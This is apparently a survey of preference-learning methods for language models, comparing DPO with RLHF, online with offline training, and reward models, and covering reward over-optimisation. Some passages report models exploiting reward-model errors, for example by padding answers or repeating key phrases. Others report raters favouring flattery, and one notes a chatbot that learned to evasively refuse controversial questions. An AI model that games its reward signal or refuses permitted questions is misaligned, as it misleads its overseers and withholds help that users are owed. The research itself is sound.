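InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a language model with 175 billion, so there is little reason to expect the two to express the same functions. Even at equal size, a reward model scores a finished answer, while a language model has to choose the first word of, say, an explanation of the moon landing before the rest exists. The optimal probability for that word therefore depends on how well every possible continuation would score and how likely the reference model is to write each one.

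Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that this makes the language model's target harder to learn than the reward itself. They worked out which method wins when one of the two models is too limited, assuming unlimited data and exact training:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
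| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win, unless the two models can express the same functions, when they are equal |

When only the language model is too limited, giving DPO fresh samples doesn't always close the gap with RLHF. When the language model and the reward model are too limited in the same way, DPO on fresh samples can beat both RLHF and standard DPO. Shi and colleagues tested this pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO on fresh samples when they froze half of the language model's layers, and worse when they gave RLHF a weak reward model. The experiments are small, but they show that neither method is better in general.

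Differences can also arise when both models are large enough. Suppose an answer has d measurable features but only k of them affect people's preferences. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which a reward model can take advantage of this but a language model cannot. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k · log d / n, while DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d / n. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, these are about 920 / n and 10,000 / n, ignoring constant factors.

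The proof doesn't establish this advantage for a practical method on large problems, because the faster rate requires an impractical search for the best small subset of features. A practical alternative has an error bound that shrinks only with the square root of n. At around d² comparisons or more, where the lower limit for DPO applies, that bound is no better than the limit. Still, in the GPT-2 experiments, reward models held up better than DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

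### Exact optimisation

With limited data, a developer may not even want the exact optimum. Suppose a dataset contains one comparison between two answers, and a rater preferred the first. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their log ratios grows, so it has no minimum at any finite gap, and β no longer keeps the model near the reference. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that this can drive the probability of even preferred answers towards zero. An unrestricted reward model has the same problem, because its score gap can also grow without limit. In practice, developers stop training early, and the result depends on when they stop.

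Reinforcement learning can also miss the optimum, because it cannot reward an answer that the model never samples. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 30, while all the others score between 0 and 2, the formula at β = 1 gives it almost all of the probability. But a million samples from the reference model have only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Without the KL penalty, training should in theory end with a model that gives only its highest-scoring answers. The Olmo 3 team dropped the penalty, but their training did not go that far. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives about the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. If so, the length of training largely controls how far the model moves, as β does in the theory.

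### An optimum the model can represent

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a model cannot reach the optimum. Its example is a model with one adjustable parameter that chooses among three answers, which have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and start out equally likely. Raising the parameter makes the second-best answer more likely and the best answer less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting of the parameter gives the probabilities in the formula for π*.

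Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst one. People usually prefer the middling answer, so DPO raises the parameter, which also makes the best answer less likely. At β = 1 the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to about 1.85. This happens even though the data are unlimited and free of errors, and every answer was well represented at the start. RLHF would do better. Its reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data, and the reinforcement learning step would then lower the parameter to raise the average reward.

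Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so Gopalan and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch to be normal. It is less clear how much harm the mismatch does in a large model, because the example depends on one parameter forcing a trade-off and on very lopsided comparisons. Still, the example shows that DPO's result can depend on which pairs people compared, even when every comparison is accurate.

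### What the comparisons cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalence of DPO and RLHF "folklore" because that equivalence assumes DPO learns the right reward for every possible answer. But training can at best make the learned reward accurate on average over answers like those in the dataset.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third, so the third appears in no comparison. Training could change the three probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The first two answers each become a tenth as likely, so the difference between their log ratios stays the same, and so does the DPO loss. But the model now gives the third answer 90% of the time, although nobody has evaluated it, and the KL divergence from the reference is infinite. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the model's own answers, so it would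 penalise the third answer as soon as the model wrote it.

Song and colleagues explain the difference between DPO and RLHF in terms of coverage, the largest factor by which a model can raise any answer's probability above its reference value. DPO has a performance guarantee only if this factor is limited for every model that training could produce, while RLHF needs a limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF optimum always has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference. With R = 2 and β = 1, that limit is 4 nats.

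This result is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' finding of the same optimum regardless of coverage. The two results differ because Song and colleagues assume limits on the reward model's scores, such as those developers impose by clipping or normalising them, but not on DPO's implied rewards. They note that RLHF would fail in the same way if a reward model could give the third answer an infinite score. So the coverage result is partly another case of mismatched reward and language models.

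Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO would end up at the counterexample, since it shows only that the loss permits such a model, but there is some evidence that models drift from the reference model in real training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own answers, which needs no extra labels. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 nats. GPT-4, as judge, preferred that model's summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for ordinary DPO. That was still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

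## Training on the model's own answers versus a fixed dataset

The most obvious possible explanation for any practical difference between DPO and RLHF is the source of the answers, since DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset and RLHF on the model's own answers. Researchers can test this directly, because DPO also works on answers newly sampled from the model.

In online DPO, the model generates new answers after every update, and a reward model or a checking program usually picks a better and a worse one. Semi-online or iterative DPO makes many updates before collecting new answers.

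Fresh pairs should help because they contain the model's current mistakes. Offline DPO also allows the model to drift towards texts that have not been judged. Fresh pairs limit this drift because such texts enter the training data soon after the model starts writing them.

But the judge is often a reward model trained on the same comparisons that offline DPO uses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore did not assume that online training works better, although its advantage is well established in areas of reinforcement learning where the true reward is available.

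### DPO against PPO

The early comparisons were between offline DPO and PPO, which differ in both the source of the answers and the algorithm. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, began with a version of Llama 2 7B that gave safe answers to 41.6% of the prompts in a safety test. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

Much of DPO's trouble came from a mismatch between the dataset and the model. DPO reached 71.8% when it followed SFT on the dataset's safe answers. It reached 99.7% after two rounds in which the model generated new answers and a reward model labeled them. However, it remained less helpful than PPO. On a scale where a published baseline model scores zero, PPO scored 1.69 and iterative DPO scored −2.96 after four rounds.

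A broader comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. PPO's average gain of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, which consisted of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. Training on that dataset with DPO had made the model much less safe.

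The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on different datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a mediocre dataset would have gained more by replacing it than by switching to PPO.

### The same loss with different samples

Tang and colleagues controlled for the algorithm by using the same loss for the online and offline versions, which differed only in the source of the answers. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The language models had 770 million parameters. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original pairs and judged the final models in place of human raters.

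At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers, and its peak performance was higher on all four tasks. The lead was clear for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and chatbot conversations. Tuning probably doesn't explain the lead, because the team searched over settings for the offline runs but used a single set for the online ones.

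In the most informative test, the team saved every pair that the online run had produced and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs with the same labels were hardly better than the original dataset, except on the chatbot conversations. Online training therefore won partly because of when the model saw each pair, not just because it saw a wider range of answers. A pair is most useful while the model still writes answers like those in it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

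Better answers didn't fix offline training either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both answers in every pair, and the 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Generating the pairs with a model close to the one about to be trained did help, and that amounts to the first step of online training.

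The offline models identified the preferred answer in a dataset pair more accurately than the online models did, but they wrote worse answers. DPO and IPO train a model to distinguish good answers from bad ones, on the assumption that it will then write good ones. In these experiments, the two skills were only weakly correlated.

### From offline to fully online

The clearest comparison of all the variants comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how many updates passed before the model wrote new answers. They also ran GRPO, the RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. GRPO is a policy-gradient method like PPO, so it adjusts the probability of each sampled answer according to its reward.

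One set of runs used maths problems, and a program scored the answers. The other used requests people had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the answers. The two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use GPT-4 models to compare answers.

| Method | Updates between new samples | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
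| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never renewed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The starting model wrote all of offline DPO's training answers, and the same judge labelled them, so the method's only disadvantage was that the answers went out of date as the model changed. This lowered its score by about five points in maths and far more on AlpacaEval. Renewing the answers every 100 updates eliminated the drop in maths. In the chat runs, training was too unstable at that interval, but intervals of 5 or 10 updates worked.

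For this model, training on fresh answers mattered much more than the choice of loss. Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same in maths, where the standard errors are above one point, and each led on one of the two chat benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, as well as adding the DPO and GRPO losses together, but neither change made a substantial difference.

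### What policy gradients still add

A single base model is thin evidence. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, ran offline DPO, online DPO and PPO on two models as baselines for a method of their own. Their online DPO collected new answers in three rounds, so it was semi-online in the terms used above. Offline DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B and 36.8% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The other two methods did better in every case, but which of them won depended on the base model and the reward model:

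| Base model | Reward model | Online DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on the same comparisons | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Public, trained on other data | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Trained on the same comparisons | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Public, trained on other data | 50.5 | 42.5 |

PPO scores nine points higher than DPO on fresh samples in one row and eight points lower in another. If policy gradients had a general advantage, it should not reverse when the base model changes.

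The best evidence for such an advantage comes from difficult programming problems. On APPS, a collection of coding exercises, Xu and colleagues gave Code Llama 34B five attempts at each introductory problem. The SFT version solved 38.6% of them, PPO raised this to 44.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. On harder contest problems, where the model could submit ten of a thousand attempts, SFT scored 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Tests checked the programs, so a poor reward model can't explain these differences.

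But iterative DPO sampled only five programs per APPS problem, and when all five failed, it used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. On the hardest problems, then, the preferred answers didn't come from the model, which is what on-policy training is supposed to avoid. PPO's advantage also depended on model size, since it scored slightly below SFT with the 7-billion-parameter model. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems that the model always failed, and in their maths runs DPO did about as well as GRPO. Policy gradients may still have an edge on problems that a model rarely solves, but the APPS runs don't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of where the answers came from.

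### Tuning, length and model judges

Tuning alone can determine the result of a comparison like this. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Normalising the rewards within each batch raised that to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Gradually updating the reference model toward the trained model brought it to the final 44.4%. If they had stopped at the first version, they would have concluded that PPO was much worse than iterative DPO.

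DPO needs tuning as well. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, used about 86,000 GPU hours to train the Phi-3 Medium model with three offline methods at many settings. One was SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log probability by its length. With the best settings for each, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. With settings at the 75th percentile, the figure fell to 44.3%. A developer who can do only a few runs would therefore see a bigger gap between the two methods than the best settings give. Gaps of a few points between online DPO and PPO could easily come from imperfect tuning too.

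Reward models tend to favour long answers, and online training exploits this bias more thoroughly than offline training can. In the chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer as training continued, so the team chose the final version of each model by a length-adjusted score. The size of PPO's largest lead also depends on how the benchmark treats long answers. With Llama and the public reward model, Yang and colleagues report that PPO beat online DPO by nine points in the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate but by only two in the raw win rate.

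The chat results also depend on scores from other language models, which can be misleading about general quality. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, online DPO raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 17.3% to 40.0% but lowered its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, from 71.0% to 63.4%. Offline DPO left the IFEval score almost unchanged at 70.2%. Averaged over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, offline DPO scored slightly higher than online DPO, at 64.2% against 63.8%. Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used online DPO on chat prompts alone, which lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

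This makes the large gains on AlpacaEval poor evidence that fresh samples produce a better model overall. The smaller gain in maths is more convincing because a program checked the answers in both training and testing. Much of online training's advantage in chat may just be that it is better at producing answers that a judge rates highly.

### Closing the gap offline

Some offline methods come close to online ones. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Llama trained with SimPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 38.2%, against 40.0% with online DPO, and the two methods were nearly level on Arena-Hard. With Qwen, SimPO was six points behind on AlpacaEval and one point ahead on Arena-Hard. Part of the apparent disadvantage of offline training therefore comes from the standard DPO loss.

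*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes a substantial part of iterative DPO's lead to the separate preference model that labels its answers. The paper's method, DP3O, gives offline DPO the benefit of such a model without generating new answers. It first fits a preference model to the dataset, then uses that model's probabilities to soften the labels, so that close comparisons influence training less than clear ones. If people chose answer A but the preference model gives A only a 70% chance of winning, an even mixture of the human label and that probability trains the language model towards 85% instead of 100%.

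They tested it on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the source of true preferences. The score is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset. Offline DPO scored 63.3%, DP3O 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7%, so DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO scored 41.2% after its first round and 61.8% after its second, and overtook offline DPO only in the third.

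The preference model can't be the whole explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap in maths, where a program, rather than a preference model, labelled the answers for every method. In the shuffling test by Tang and colleagues, the offline run learned from the preference model's labels and still did worse than the online run. The DP3O result fits both explanations if better labels account for about half of the difference in that experiment and fresh answers for the rest.

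Mixing old and new data is another compromise. Yang and colleagues' MetaAPO trains a small network to predict which prompts would benefit from new answers, and generates them only for those prompts. It needed 58% as many new answers as online DPO and scored slightly higher than online DPO and PPO on AlpacaEval with both base models tested. Its developers also ran the baselines, so the saving in answers is better established than the small lead in quality.

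### What each method costs

Most of the time in online training goes to generating and scoring answers. On eight H100 processors, Yang and colleagues spent 337 minutes on this for online DPO and 58 minutes on the training itself. PPO took more than twice as long in total, partly because it trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward. The times below come from two experiments with different models and hardware, so only times in the same column are comparable.

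| Method | Needs besides the model and its reference | Hours, Zhang and colleagues | Hours, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Nothing | 0.9 | – |
| DP3O | A preference model | 1.6 | – |
| MetaAPO | A judge, a small selection network and some new answers | – | 3.1 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | A judge and new answers every round | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| PPO | A judge, constant generation and a model that predicts rewards | – | 15.6 |
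| GRPO | A judge and a group of new answers to every prompt | – | – |

GRPO avoids PPO's extra model by using the group average, but each update must process the whole group. Online DPO needs less memory because it trains on two answers per prompt. With semi-online DPO, many machines can also generate and score answers in parallel between renewals, without waiting for the latest parameters. Lanchantin and colleagues lost little accuracy by renewing less often, so semi-online DPO is probably the best default for a developer who has a decent judge.

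All these costs are for setups where a model or a program does the judging. If people had to label every new pair, their wages would probably exceed the cost of computing.

### When offline training is good enough

How much a model gains from training on its own answers depends on how far its behaviour has to change. According to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, training on a fixed dataset can work well when the best answers are already fairly likely under the reference model. For example, a chatbot that often writes friendly, accurate replies and sometimes stiff ones only needs to write the friendly ones more often. If the best answers are rare, training on the model's own answers can approach them in stages, because each update makes somewhat better answers common enough to appear in the next sample. A fixed dataset contains these intermediate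 answers only if someone has collected them.

The dataset should also resemble what the model writes. A developer can achieve this with little compute by having the starting model generate the answers once, or by first running SFT on the preferred answers. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, that SFT step raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Offline DPO is also a sensible choice when a later stage of reinforcement learning will correct what it misses, as in Olmo 3.

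Offline training is safer when the labels are very noisy. Zhang and colleagues repeated their Pythia experiment with some of the preferences reversed at random. With 30% reversed, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, getting worse with every round. The preference model had learned almost nothing from such noisy data, and each round trained the language model on new mistakes made by the preference model.

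## What a separate reward model adds

In most online training, a reward model labels the new answers. Using one usually helps in practice, even when it learned from the same comparisons that offline DPO would use and so should in theory add nothing. Swamy and colleagues ran experiments to find out why.

### A controlled comparison

The team trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT on about 117,000 example summaries, they used the same 93,000 human comparisons to train the language model with offline DPO and to train a reward model, which was the same network with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

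In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. No person had to judge these summaries, which numbered about 2.3 million. The online version used the same loss, optimiser and number of updates as the offline version. The model wrote all its summaries before training began, so this was a single round of iterative DPO, not continuous online training.

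With GPT-4o as judge, the online model's summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's. The gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the comparisons.

More surprisingly, the reward model could improve a language model that had already finished offline DPO. The team had the reward model label that model's summaries, and training on the new pairs produced a better model than a second pass over the original comparisons did. The retrained model also did better on a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o and instead combines fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference model.

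### Five explanations that fall short

Tang and colleagues concluded that a model's own answers are more useful to train on than other answers. Swamy and colleagues object that, in principle, a developer could calculate the best language model from the reward model without sampling any answers. But nobody can do that calculation for a real language model, and Tang and colleagues found in their shuffling test that the timing of the answers matters.

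Offline DPO may also fail to keep the model near the reference model. That probably contributes to the gap, but Song and colleagues had already found that adding a KL penalty does not close all of it. The online and offline runs here also used the same regularisation, and SimPO does well without any reference model.

One experiment provides evidence against the explanation that online training is simply an easier optimisation problem. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. But when the team added prompts from the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the number of pairs the reward model labelled, the win rate barely changed.

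Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The original comparisons included summaries from many models, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. With this dataset, online DPO that started from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, so the reward model gave no advantage in the first round. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.

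The last of the five is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The team compared an ordinary reward model with two judges that compute scores from a language model's token probabilities. One was DPO's implicit reward, and the other left out the reference model. The ordinary reward model was best at selecting from new samples, and DPO's implicit reward was worst. The order was the same on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so the advantage isn't specific to unfamiliar answers and still needs an explanation.

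### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where judging a route only requires knowing that it must reach the exit without passing through a wall, but walking it requires knowing the right direction at every point. This difference is known as the generation-verification gap.

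The reward model and the language model are nearly the same network, so neither has fewer possible functions to search through. The argument must therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If they do, relatively few comparisons are needed to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning or online DPO then looks for the language model whose outputs it scores highest. This search covers only language models that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas offline DPO searches among all the language models it can represent, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward model.

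Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result if it could search only this smaller set and the models could represent the relevant optima. They know of no practical way to restrict the search in this way without first training a reward model.

Shi and colleagues' theory gives reward models an advantage when few features matter. Some independent evidence suggests that human preferences are simple in this sense. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the features available to it.

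Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model selected the best of n summaries about as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one did not noticeably help. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, but the result probably holds only within limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on a broad range of instructions, and the larger ones gave better results.

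### Where judging is as hard as producing

If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging a response is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

They first shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves almost no planning to do. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. In the other test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the right order. To judge by this metric, a model would have to know the reference summary for each post, so it could just write that summary. Online DPO gave no improvement, although there was room for some, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

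Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A dataset can cover two-word answers much more fully than long ones, so offline DPO has less room to drift away from the data. And a reward model without access to the reference summaries will give poor labels, which would hurt training whatever the reason good labels help. The narrow-dataset experiment is also hard to explain with the theory, because judging was still easier than writing but the first round of online training had no advantage.

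In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the model also has to learn to produce good answers. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though the language model behind it never produced a correct route.

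This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since the start, not on how high it is. With β at 0.1, a correct answer needs to become at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start to have a one-point lead over wrong answers. If its probability started at one in a trillion, that increase would raise it to only about one in 45 million.

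Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the implicit reward's dependence on specific wording. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up token probabilities, and raising the probability of one word can lower that of its synonyms. In one test, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both were perfect on those phrasings, but on paraphrases the ordinary reward model stayed perfect while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. With realistic chat data, the ordinary reward model was again more robust to paraphrase and translation, but it had no general advantage when the subject changed from chat to maths or code.

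These experiments measured how well the models judge answers, not how good a language model becomes after training on their judgments. They weaken the generation-verification gap as an explanation of why ordinary reward models are more accurate, but the gap could still make a good language model harder to learn directly. The safest conclusion for now is that a separate reward model helps because it generalises better from the same comparisons and can label the new answers a language model writes as it trains. It is not yet clear why it generalises better.

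### Over-optimisation

A reward model also has errors, and training against it tends to exploit them. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in an artificial setup, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT replaced the human judges and defined the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers used it to label which of two answers was better, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models using either PPO or best-of-n.

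The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The number a sets the initial benefit of optimisation, and b sets how quickly errors cancel it. If a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 150 samples, and falls to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with a at 1 and b at 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 at 7.4 nats and falls to zero at about 55 nats. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

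For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change, probably because optimised answers differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the dataset, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance, selecting high scores would still raise quality, on average by half as much as the score.

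Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

The KL penalty helped less than its role in the theory would suggest. It kept the model from moving as far but did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

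Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same result, so the two methods can have equal divergence without having optimised equally. When the team compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. This supports Shlegeris's view that there is no general reason to expect worse distortions from reinforcement learning, at least for average quality. The team did not look for the rare, extreme failures in LawrenceC's example.

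### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, finding that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, provided the KL divergence is large enough to use them.

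If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of m answers exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations when m is large. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, so each additional comparison helps less than the one before. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In the theoretical model, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 nats of extra KL divergence.

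The team trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest model, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the formula when the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels. The evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root in the formula. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, so they have not shown that the formula holds when a language model is trained against the reward.

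More data and better architectures may reduce the errors without eliminating them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still warn in *VRM* that language models can raise their scores by repeating key phrases or adding irrelevant details.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also suffers from overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven regularisation strengths and three model sizes, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

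As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while IPO with the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

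Penalising long answers didn't remove the decline, so length was not the only problem. Rafailov and colleagues mainly blame the weakness in the loss that Song and colleagues described, which lets probability drift to answers outside the dataset. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues trained a network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

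The findings of Razin and colleagues suggest another way the same failure could happen. If training on one good answer can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase, a model may become less likely to write other good answers even as it gets better at ranking the pairs in the dataset. The researchers did not test this on the quality of generated text, but it would fit Rafailov and colleagues' finding that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among models of the same size. A developer who tracks only those two measures could therefore miss the decline.

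### What belongs to learned rewards in general

The main benefit of a reward model is that it can label new answers with little effort. This benefit does not require reinforcement learning or human judges. Swamy and colleagues got it with DPO updates, and in their narrow-dataset experiment GPT-4o had supplied the preferences. Best-of-n also depends on the ability to label new answers, and DP3O brought some of the benefit to offline DPO.

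Over-optimisation is just as general. It occurs with best-of-n, PPO and DPO, and Gao and colleagues found it in experiments where no person labelled the comparisons. SFT on fixed demonstrations and training with a checking program avoid the errors of a learned score, but a program that checks only the final number will still reward a faulty derivation if that number is correct.

Keeping the reward model separate makes its errors easier to deal with. Developers can test it before using it, combine it with others, or retrain it on judgments of the language model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total amount of optimisation over k rounds of retraining would add b · d · log k to the final gold reward. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds, which they had not tested, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. With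 offline DPO, the learned reward is part of the language model, so developers have no separate reward model to fix.

All these measurements also treat the labels as correct. Human raters may choose answers that only seem to be what they want, including answers that flatter them. A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, would then reproduce the raters' mistakes more accurately.

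## Whether the feedback has to come from humans

If human raters sometimes prefer flattery to the truth, a developer could keep the rest of RLHF and let a language model do the rating. The reward model and the reinforcement learning work the same way whether a person or a model chooses the preferred responses, so this swap is easy to test.

### Constitutional AI

Human raters had rewarded a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic for evasive replies to harmful requests, and it learned the bad habit of refusing many controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then replaced the human judgments of harmlessness with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles.

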